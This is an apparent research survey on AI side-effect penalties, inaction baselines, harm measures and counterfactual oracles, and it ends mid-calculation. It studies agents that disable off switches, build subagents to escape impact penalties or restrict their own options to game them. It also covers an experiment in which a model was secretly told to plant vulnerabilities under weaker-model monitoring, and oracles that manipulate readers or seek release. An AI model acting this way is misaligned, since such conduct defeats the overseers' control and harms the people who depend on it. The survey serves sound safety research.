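The stepwise baseline has to be repaired before it can deal with the falling vase. Krakovna and colleagues do this with rollouts, which are forecasts of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. They compare a forecast that starts just after the action with one that starts from the world where the agent skipped it. The value of each forecast is a weighted average over future steps:

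(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V₀ is the value now, V₁ the value one step later, and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. Let the value be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 afterwards, and let γ be 0.9. If the agent doesn't drop the vase, the forecast is worth 1. If the agent drops it and it breaks two steps later, the forecast is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, so the agent immediately loses 0.81β. If the fall takes ten steps, the loss is about 0.35β, so distant consequences count for less.

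The agent is now penalized for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion. But it is penalized whether or not the effect happens, so it has no reason to prevent it afterwards. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) illustrates this problem with an agent that drives along a straight road from A to B. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving unless the agent does something. Partway along there is a red light with a pedestrian crossing.

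Suppose hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 100. The agent receives this penalty when it leaves A, because the forecast from that moment ends in a collision. If the reward for reaching B is large enough, the agent sets off anyway. At the red light, doing nothing means driving on, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty. Braking would depart from the default and might carry its own penalty, so the agent runs the light.

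In the inaction baseline, the car never leaves A and the pedestrian is safe, so the agent would be penalized for a collision when it happened, and it brakes. Braking offsets the effect of accelerating, and in this case offsetting is desirable. Similarly, an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop should close it on the way out, but with the stepwise baseline the open door soon becomes part of the default.

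So a baseline that rules out all offsetting also removes the reason to clean up. Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of its task, and neither kind of inaction baseline contains that information. Vika proposes using the task reward to supply it. The designers would keep the inaction baseline that encourages cleaning up, and reward the agent for every step on which the task remains done instead of once on completion. If an intact vase brings a penalty of 2 per step and a reward of 3, the agent gains 1 per step by leaving it alone. Where designers can't write such a reward, they could restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward.

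This works for a vase, which does nothing once it is safe, but a cured patient is a harder case. In the inaction baseline the patient is dead, so everything the patient goes on to do, such as having children or starting a business, counts as the agent's impact. A reward for keeping the patient healthy would stop the agent from undoing the cure, but the agent could still try to limit its impact by keeping the patient at home. Restarting the baseline after the cure would avoid this, provided the reward arrives then and not earlier.

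In the comments, Armstrong argued that the pedestrian example shows a need for more knowledge of meaning, since a pedestrian's death is bad and a pigeon taking flight is fine. Vika replied that a good deviation measure can distinguish the two, because hitting a pedestrian removes more options. Another commenter, who works on attainable utility, conceded that a penalty based on the agent's options would miss some effects, such as a vase broken on the other side of the planet, which barely changes what the agent can do.

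### What "the AI did nothing" means

When an agent does nothing in a gridworld, everything else stays as it was. In the real world, people react to an AI that does nothing, and their reaction depends on why it did nothing. They may never have switched it on, it may be on but silent, or they may be using something else instead.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turned on as their baseline. To make that world possible, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and they condition on the gas having blocked it. They note that a causal counterfactual might be preferable, but they use conditioning for simplicity. This does little harm here because the blocking is random.

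They also see a further problem, which is that people whose AI fails to start will probably just try again.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI reads scans, and the penalty covers one yes-or-no question, whether a patient with a treatable tumour gets treatment in time. Armstrong and Levinstein's R is then the difference between two probabilities of timely treatment. That probability is 0.9 if the AI reads scans well and 0.1 if it misses nearly every tumour.

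| What "did nothing" means | Chance of treatment in the baseline | Penalty for reading scans well | Penalty for missing nearly every tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switched on, so radiologists read the scans | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Failed to start, so staff restart it an hour later | Same as with the AI | 0 | 0 |
| Switched on but silent, so staff wait for its reports | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Replaced by an older program | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

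Two of the four readings make the penalty useless or worse. If staff restart the AI in the comparison world, the same AI acts in both worlds, so none of its behaviour counts as impact. If they keep waiting for a silent AI, the penalty is heavy for good work and zero for missing the tumours. This second reading becomes more misleading as people depend more on a system, because its silence then does more damage. The car on the winding road has the same problem on a smaller scale.

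Vika treats doing nothing as comparable to never being deployed, and says that if somebody dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. That seems right for an agent nobody was relying on. But people rely on the hospital's AI, so doing nothing is different from never having been deployed.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider giving the AI a replacement, a person or chatbot in the same box that sends a message if the AI stays off. A coherent message is then no longer evidence that the AI is on. But the AI can minimize its penalty by imitating the replacement perfectly, which would not be very useful.

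To get more use out of the AI, the designers change what the two worlds have in common. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The designers compare only worlds in which the owners announce that it did. The AI is therefore allowed to make this one-in-a-thousand success likely, but its world must otherwise resemble one in which a random pick happened to win.

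Another of their proposals uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Deflecting an asteroid is a very large impact, so a single low-impact AI would not do it. Instead, Alice calculates one coordinate with a goal that counts only worlds in which Bob is off, and Bob calculates the other with a goal that counts only worlds in which Alice is off. The laser misses in the worlds each goal counts, so little changes there, but in the actual world both AIs are on and the laser hits.

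The trick fails if either AI can see that the other is on, because it would then have to plan for a world that its own observations contradict. Armstrong and Levinstein say its behaviour would probably become undefined. They also looked for a way to extend low impact from the imagined world to the actual one, but found a counterexample. A plan that has no effect if the other AI is off but leads to nuclear war if it is on would count as low impact, because the penalty covers only the world where the other AI is off.

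### Harm and the default action

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty counts good changes as well as bad ones. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose penalising only harm, following a widely accepted philosophical account on which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Their measure compares each person's actual utility with the utility that the same person would have had under a default action:

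harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

The agent then maximises U − λ × harm, where λ is its aversion to causing harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so its survival rate is also 80%. Doctors prefer Treatment 1 because Treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without treatment. If it kills without regard to who would have recovered, those people are half of the 20% it kills, or 10% of all patients.

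Armstrong and Levinstein's R, applied to survival alone, would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both treatments. It compares survival rates in two groups of worlds, and those rates are the same whichever treatment the doctors use. To distinguish the treatments, the agent has to know what would have happened to a particular patient, which is a counterfactual in the strict sense.

The answer still depends on the default. The last column of this table applies the same definition with Treatment 1 as the default, assuming that the two treatments' effects are independent:

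| Action | Survival | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

A doctor who sends everyone home harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but does more harm than a doctor who uses Treatment 2 if the default is Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. Those choices are sensible, but they come from knowledge of medicine, not from the definition. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action, and its definition also depends on the choice of default. If the default is that a waiter receives a tip, a customer who leaves none has harmed the waiter. The paper acknowledges that reasonable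 people may disagree about the right default in a case such as euthanasia.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions and what actually happened will favour needless harm in some environments. This includes objectives that people have trained with feedback to discourage harm. For each such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes its best policy needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as well for the person with less harm. Retraining in the changed environment doesn't help. The harm-penalised objective never has this fault. The theorem is a strong argument for counterfactual reasoning, although it takes the definition of harm and the default action as given.

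Richens and colleagues found that, in a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but the drug's effect by only 2%.

All this requires a causal model of the patients, and the model that matters is the agent's. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can learn about an AI's own estimate of harm by watching what it does. They assume that the AI correctly predicts the results of each decision in its training environment, and that outcomes are simply good or bad. Let a be the chance of a good outcome under the default and b the chance under the AI's decision. The formula printed in the paper has b where its definition of harm requires 1 − b. With that corrected, the theorem says

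max(0, a − b) ≤ the AI's estimate of harm ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

For either treatment, a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, so the estimate can be anything from 0 to 0.2. An AI that gives patients Treatment 2 may believe that everyone it kills would have died anyway, or that they all would have lived. Both beliefs are consistent with everything an observer could record, so designers can't fully check a harm penalty from behaviour and outcomes alone. They also need some knowledge of the AI's causal model.

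### A baseline for judging catastrophe

A baseline can also be used to evaluate an agent without being part of its reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference values to distinguish disasters from merely disappointing results. Baseline value is how good things would be, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value is how good they would be, by the same preferences, if the world followed a course unrelated to them. In the game Minecraft, such a course might leave random blocks or only air in place of a city that a player had spent years building.

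Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

A robot that knocks over a vase lowers V slightly below the baseline. An agent that destroys everything people have built lowers V to the orthogonal value, where η is 1. The definition is designed to let V fall even further, since a malicious agent could do more damage than an indifferent one.

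Marklund and colleagues point out that they use a baseline to assess behaviour, while work on side effects uses one to constrain it. The agent therefore gains nothing by offsetting, and a badly chosen baseline misleads the evaluators rather than the agent. In their gridworld example, orthogonal value is 0 and baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the state people had already reached before deployment, and 3.7 from improvements they would have made without the agent. An agent that achieves 4 has therefore gone 49% of the way to catastrophe. If the evaluators had assumed that the world would stay in its starting state, the baseline would have been 4.1, and the same agent would have gone only 2% of the way.

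## Attainable utility preservation: comparing each action with doing nothing

Relative reachability penalises an agent for losing access to possible states of the world. In a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Alexander Turner proposed a broader method, which he called attainable utility preservation. It penalises the agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue goals other than its own. A goal's attainable utility is how much of that goal the agent could achieve if it started now.

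Attainable utility preservation starts from the fact that designers rarely write down the right goal the first time. If an agent stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals, it can probably still pursue the right one once its designers work out what that is, which it couldn't do after turning the planet into paperclips.

The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve other goals as well as losses, because an agent that gathers power gets better at achieving almost every goal. A penalty for losses alone would also leave the agent free to avoid shutdown, as in Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test.

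### The penalty, with two auxiliary rewards

In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) set out in *Conservative Agency*, the designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand in for the goals they might turn out to want. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total of auxiliary reward i that the agent can expect, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a and then pursues that reward as well as it can. The agent's actual reward is

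task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where λ sets how much the penalty matters, and the scale is usually the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅). Dividing by it means that the units of the auxiliary rewards make no difference.

Suppose a factory robot has to fetch a part. There are two auxiliary rewards, one for keeping the floor clean and one for stacking pallets. If the robot does nothing for a moment, it could still earn 10 from cleaning or 6 from stacking, so the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. Let λ be 1.

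| Action | Task reward | Attainable from cleaning | Attainable from stacking | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the paint | 0.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.775 |
| Knock the paint over | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Take over a second robot | 1.2 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 0.575 |

Without the penalty, the robot would take over its colleague. With it, the robot walks round the paint.

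These auxiliary rewards are obviously relevant to a factory, but Turner expected random ones to work too. An agent's abilities to achieve seemingly unrelated goals tend to rise and fall together, because being broken, trapped or out of resources makes nearly all of them harder to achieve.

### What the agent does after doing nothing

The value Q_i(s, ∅) describes an agent that does nothing for one step and then maximizes the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues show how much the later steps matter. In their example, people will switch an agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on. With a discount factor of γ, staying on forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments.

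Disabling the switch at the first step has a value of 250. If the agent does nothing at the first step and then resumes optimising, it disables the switch at the second step and stays on. Turner and colleagues value this at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. (They don't count the step spent waiting, although the agent is on during it. Counting it would reduce the penalty to 0.) If the agent stays idle instead, people switch it off, so the value of doing nothing is close to 0 and the penalty is about 250.

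The same action can get almost no penalty or a very large one, depending on what the agent would have done next. To stop an agent from disabling its off switch, the right assumption is clearly that it would have done nothing. The agent can apply this assumption using the same idle forecasts that detect the falling vase, by comparing its attainable utilities at the end of each forecast. Turner's 2018 version already worked roughly like this. If the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down, the agent calculates the penalty for the second step by comparing "open the door, cross the room, wait" with "open the door, wait, wait".

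An agent that judges each action by assuming it will stop afterward will avoid anything that is dangerous to abandon halfway. In one of Turner's 2018 gridworlds, the agent had to cross the path of a dog. It waited until its plan was nearly over, because it was penalized for forecasts in which it stopped in the dog's way. Turner listed among the method's flaws that it "leans heavily on counterfactuals".

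### The gridworld tests of 2019

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. An agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points if it caused a particular side effect. The side effects were irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The researchers drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random for each trial and set λ to 0.67.

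| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method, with idle forecasts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One idle step, then resume | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
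| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The off-switch column matches the calculation above. The agent that assumed it would resume after one idle step left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that setting it was useless for ordinary tasks, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every attainable utility to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative.

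The agents that used forecasts had perfect models of their worlds, so the tests give little evidence about what happens when a forecast is wrong. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their choices of baseline and of which changes to count, so the comparison is weaker evidence against relative reachability than it looks. It is more surprising that random rewards worked at all, and that five were enough in the crate world.

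### A larger test in SafeLife

Gridworlds of this kind have a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley built a much harder test, SafeLife, and wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that attainable utility preservation needed further research before it could work in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

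SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent can destroy a moving pattern just by approaching it. The agents earned rewards for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The side-effect score measured how far the green patterns at the end differed from what they would have become without the agent, so the evaluation also required an inaction baseline.

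Learning dozens of random rewards in such a world would have taken far too long, so the researchers used one. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. This number, which was unrelated to the task, became the auxiliary reward. The agent trained for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward it could attain after each action. It then trained on the task for another 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers compared it with an agent trained without the penalty, using the standard learning algorithm PPO.

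| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, led to fewer side effects on the second and third tasks. On the fourth task, where the world kept changing by itself, this penalty usually left the agent wandering with no reward.

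These results are good for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but they have limits. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, and nobody could say why. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving. This kind of penalty, which is calculated as if the agent resumes acting after one idle step, had also failed the off-switch test in 2019, and none of the four SafeLife tasks had an off switch.

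### Disagreeing with one's later self

An agent can also change the comparison by changing what it is able to do. Armstrong's 2020 post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* gives an example. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, which the robot is not trying to press. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps, starting and ending seven steps from the red button and passing within three steps of it.

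Suppose the red button is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step needed to reach it. The robot's attainable utility is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, at the start, seven steps away, and 0.9³, or 0.73, at the nearest point, three steps away. Walking towards the button raises it by 0.25, and walking away lowers it by 0.25. Both changes add to the penalty, which totals 0.50 for the walk.

Now suppose the robot can first, without using any time, block itself from turning towards the red button for twelve turns. The red button is then at least fifteen turns away, and the robot receives a single penalty of 0.48 − 0.21 = 0.27. It can then walk to the blue button without further penalty, because moving along the route no longer brings the red button any closer. Wherever the robot stood, it would have to wait for the block to expire. The block reduces the total penalty by 0.23, so the robot would give up nearly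 that much task reward to block itself.

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give something up to restrict its own later choices. People do this when they expect to be tempted. This robot is restricting its counterfactual self, the imaginary robot in the penalty calculation that heads for the red button at every step. It expects no temptation, because its actual later self was never going to press the button.

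Armstrong first makes the argument for the stepwise baseline, as here, and then extends it to the inaction and starting-state baselines named in the post's title. With those two, the comparison robot stays where it began, seven steps from the red button, and the real robot is penalized whenever it is closer than that. The real robot therefore gains by making sure that it could never reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

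Turner had proved in 2018 that an agent using his measure expects to rate any plan the same way later as it does now. Armstrong's example is compatible with that, because the robot can rate every plan consistently and still prefer the one that begins by restricting its own actions. A commenter agreed that every baseline has the problem but thought the results might sometimes be welcome, since an agent might gain a narrow ability in place of a general one. That is true of the robot and the red button, but it is less reassuring when only the penalty was measuring the ability the agent gives up.

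### Building a second agent

The penalty measures what one agent could achieve. If that agent builds another, the new agent's abilities don't count directly toward it. Armstrong described the consequences in a series of posts in 2020, which he later combined in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The second agent can pursue the first agent's real goal while what the first agent could achieve itself stays close to the baseline. The measured penalty is then low, although the two together have far more influence than the designers meant to allow. Turner's 2018 post had claimed the opposite, that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one.

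How much a second agent undermines an impact measure depends on the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the first agent can do nothing once the second exists. The penalty then compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it is zero under any measure of deviation. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that a second agent completely undermines every impact measure that uses this baseline, including the kind he helped design, which compares a very long list of facts about the world. A list of facts still works with the inaction baseline, because neither agent acts in the comparison world and anything the second one does counts as a difference.

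Using a second agent undermines attainable utility more than it undermines relative reachability, as Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures*. Relative reachability was supposed to keep the agent able to reach many states, and it still can when there is a second agent. But attainable utility was supposed to limit the agent's power, and it doesn't count the power that has moved to the second agent.

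One reply was that the first agent would be penalised for building the second. A forecast in which the first agent idles also contains whatever the second agent does in the meantime, and some of that will affect the auxiliary rewards. The designers could also add a reward that registers the moment of building. Armstrong answered that the penalty for building comes only once, so it has to be larger than all the penalties the agent would have incurred without help. If ordinary work incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step for a thousand steps, the agent can avoid a total of 100 by accepting a single penalty of 20. He also thought that a reward for registering the moment of building would need a general definition of a second agent, which he suspected nobody could give. The other side replied that the reward only has to recognise the state before the building starts. Even if that is right, nobody in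 the exchange showed that the penalty would be large enough.

### Adjusting the penalty weight during use

Turner's method also leaves the designers to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed weight with one that changes after every action. They also replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and those of a baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The system takes the action with the highest value of utility − λ × penalty, observes a loss between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

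new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the designers will accept, and η is the step size. If α is 0.05, one violation raises λ as much as nineteen actions without a violation lower it.

If λ reaches some level L, the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the system always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action never causes a loss, so λ can't rise much beyond L, and this limits the number of violations. After n actions, starting from a weight of λ₀,

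average loss ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

For instance, if α is 0.05, λ₀ is 0, L is 3 and η is 0.3, the bound is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In their main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. They scored each patch using ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown four random files from the project. The baseline was the least thorough patch, which was always honest.

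| Method | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept violations close to its targets, but the agent performed much worse. At the 5% target, it retained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that the unsupervised agent gained over the baseline. It lost less performance in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure with moral choices, where a 10% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward only from 54 to 49.

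Overman and Bayati also compared the method with a fixed weight λ in a gridworld where the number of animals the agent might harm rose and fell with the seasons. At about the same violation rate, the agent with the adjustable weight got a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with the fixed weight. In one winter run, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps in a row when there were few animals it could harm.

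This removes the guesswork about λ. Overseers can also score an action directly, so they don't have to consider what the agent would do after doing nothing unless they choose to. The method still needs a baseline. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing one in the software experiment, and with a target of 10% the violation rate stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. This is good evidence that the choice among several reasonable baselines matters little. But a harmful baseline can keep the system from meeting its target. Suppose the baseline action causes a loss one time in five and the target is one in ten. The weight will keep rising until the system takes only the baseline action, and it will still cause a loss one time in five. This could not happen in the text adventures, because the baseline was whichever available action had the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations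 beyond that minimum.

The guarantee also applies to a long-run average, and the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say this makes the method a poor fit for extremely rare catastrophes.

### Fixing the default in a contract

If the choice of default matters so much, an agent's operator has a reason to choose whichever one makes the agent look harmless. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with this by treating the default as a term in an insurance contract. Before taking any action with outside consequences, the agent must pay a toll equal to the action's extra risk over a safe default. The contract lists the defaults in advance, and the operator can't change the list after seeing the toll. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for making a trade is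 a simulated trade.

The toll is the risk of loss under do(action) minus the risk under do(default), with the agent following the same fixed policy afterwards in both cases. Suppose paying an invoice has an expected loss of 12, because the invoice might be fraudulent, and the default, drafting the payment for approval, has an expected loss of 2. If risk is just expected loss, the toll is 10. If the default were instead to ignore the invoice, and late fees made its expected loss 15, the toll would be −3, and Chen's scheme would charge nothing. Chen says the toll has no unique value until somebody has fixed the default, the later policy, the measure of risk, the set of models and the boundary of the contract.

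Each agent has a budget, and a gate blocks any action whose estimated toll exceeds what is left. As long as the estimates are high enough, the agent can't run up more risk than its budget covers. Within one contract boundary, it also can't get around the limit by splitting up an action, because the tolls depend only on its total exposure. Ten payments of $100 use up as much of the budget as one of $1,000.

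Fixing the default in advance stops the operator or the agent from altering the comparison later, but if the contract names the wrong default, the agent's actions will still be compared with it. The second agent is also still a problem, because Chen's result about splitting doesn't automatically cover actions that an agent routes through a proxy outside the boundary. Whoever writes the contract therefore has to decide which other agents count as the same one.

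## Counterfactual oracles: scoring answers that nobody reads

An oracle only answers questions, but it can still change the world because people act on what they read. A counterfactual oracle's comparison world is one in which nobody reads its answer. Its designers occasionally make that world real, so unlike the designers of an impact measure, they don't have to estimate it.

### How accuracy can reward a bank run

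Suppose an oracle's owners reward it for accurate predictions. If investors trust the oracle, they buy when it predicts that share prices will rise and sell when it predicts a fall, and their trades make either prediction come true. Rubi and Johannes use this example in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* to show that several answers can be valid, which leaves the oracle to pick one. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts, and self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it. A performative prediction can also make itself false. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers this possibility for an oracle with great influence on the market.

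Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability of p, the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The published and real probabilities agree at 10%, 60% and 90%, so there are three self-consistent forecasts.

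Suppose the newspaper rewards the AI with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected reward for reporting its true belief, provided that the report can't affect the outcome. One such rule, the quadratic score, is twice the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. The scores below are not in the paper, but they follow from the paper's formula.

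| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI gets its highest score by announcing that a run is certain, which almost guarantees one. Confident forecasts score better than hesitant ones when they come true, so the AI gains by making the outcome more certain, even though it has no goal that concerns the bank. The forecast is slightly too high, since the real chance of a run is 94.6%.

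Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under any scoring rule that makes an honest report the only optimal one in ordinary cases, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which a different forecast scores higher. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, designers can choose a rule that brings the highest-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one, but they can't do this with three or more outcomes. Even a perfectly self-consistent forecast might be the 90% one. Rubi and Johannes point out that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or a hostile superintelligence is in control.

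### Paying only for erased answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and being free would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give an answer that gets it released. Its owners could remove this incentive by switching it off before anybody read its answer, but then it would also have no reason to answer well.

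Their solution is to hide the answer at random. Let F be the quantity that people ask about, such as a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. On most occasions the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally an erasure event E occurs, and nobody reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits until it can measure F, and then gives the oracle a score. The reward is

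I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not, and S is a proper scoring rule.

A simple choice for S is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is then

P(E) × E[−(F − o)² | E] = −P(E) × (Var[F | E] + (E[F | E] − o)²)

where Var[F | E] measures how much F varies around its average when an erasure occurs. The answer can't change P(E), because the draw is random. It can't change the average or the variance of F in an erasure either, because nobody reads it. That leaves only the final squared term, which the oracle reduces to zero by answering

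o = E[F | E]

This is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

A manipulative answer works only if somebody reads it, and in that case the reward is already fixed at 0. If the answer is erased, the same answer would score badly as a forecast. This is effective disbelief again, applied to the event that somebody reads the answer, so the oracle must be unable to influence the draw that decides whether the answer is erased. Otherwise it would gain by making erasures rarer, because the squared-error score is never above 0.

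The automatic system also has to be able to grade the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the system receives the result.

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, and his own example shows how much preparation one question can take. To find the best of a million AI safety projects, the funders first commit to picking two teams at random if there is an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. One contestant suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum in some future period, which people would have to write themselves in an erasure. Another entry, about predicting the news, came with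 a warning that the oracle will never predict a disaster that destroys it or its grading system, because it could never be scored for doing so.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, company 1 makes a profit of 25, company 2 makes 24, and so on down to 0 for company 26. If the public sees the forecast, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes

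0.7 × unpublished profit + 0.6 × forecast

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company's number as input, output a forecast, and learned only from erasures.

Company 20 makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and the trained oracle answers 6. When the public reads that answer, the profit rises to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A self-consistent forecast must satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5.

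During training, the network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. Under these rules, a perfectly trained oracle's published forecast is too low by 30% of the profit the company would make if the forecast were not published, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 over the 26 companies.

The experiment confirms that training only on erased answers produces forecasts of what would happen if the forecast were not published. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because the network was far too simple to have discovered any.

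Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that the lower number is at least easy to interpret, because it is what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast, whereas people can't tell where a self-consistent forecast will lie unless they understand the world very well. He also shows that the design doesn't need a reward. A system that predicts the next item in a series of observations can do the same job if every erasure adds a special marker to the series. Its owners then ask for the prediction that would follow the marker.

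They can also ask for the prediction without the marker, and the difference between the two predictions shows how much influence the prediction could have. For company 20 the difference is 4.5. But the prediction without the marker is self-confirming, so it would be safer for an automatic system to compare the two and show people only the difference.

### When people can ask another oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, people must not ask another oracle the same question. They give no numbers for this, but some are easy to calculate from their company model.

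Suppose company 20 has two identical oracles. Each has a 1% chance of erasure, independently of the other, and the company publishes whichever answer survives. An oracle gets a score only when its own answer disappears. In 99% of those cases the company publishes the other oracle's answer, so the profit is 4.2 + 0.6o. In the remaining 1% nobody sees a forecast, and the profit is 6. Since the two oracles give the same answer, o must satisfy

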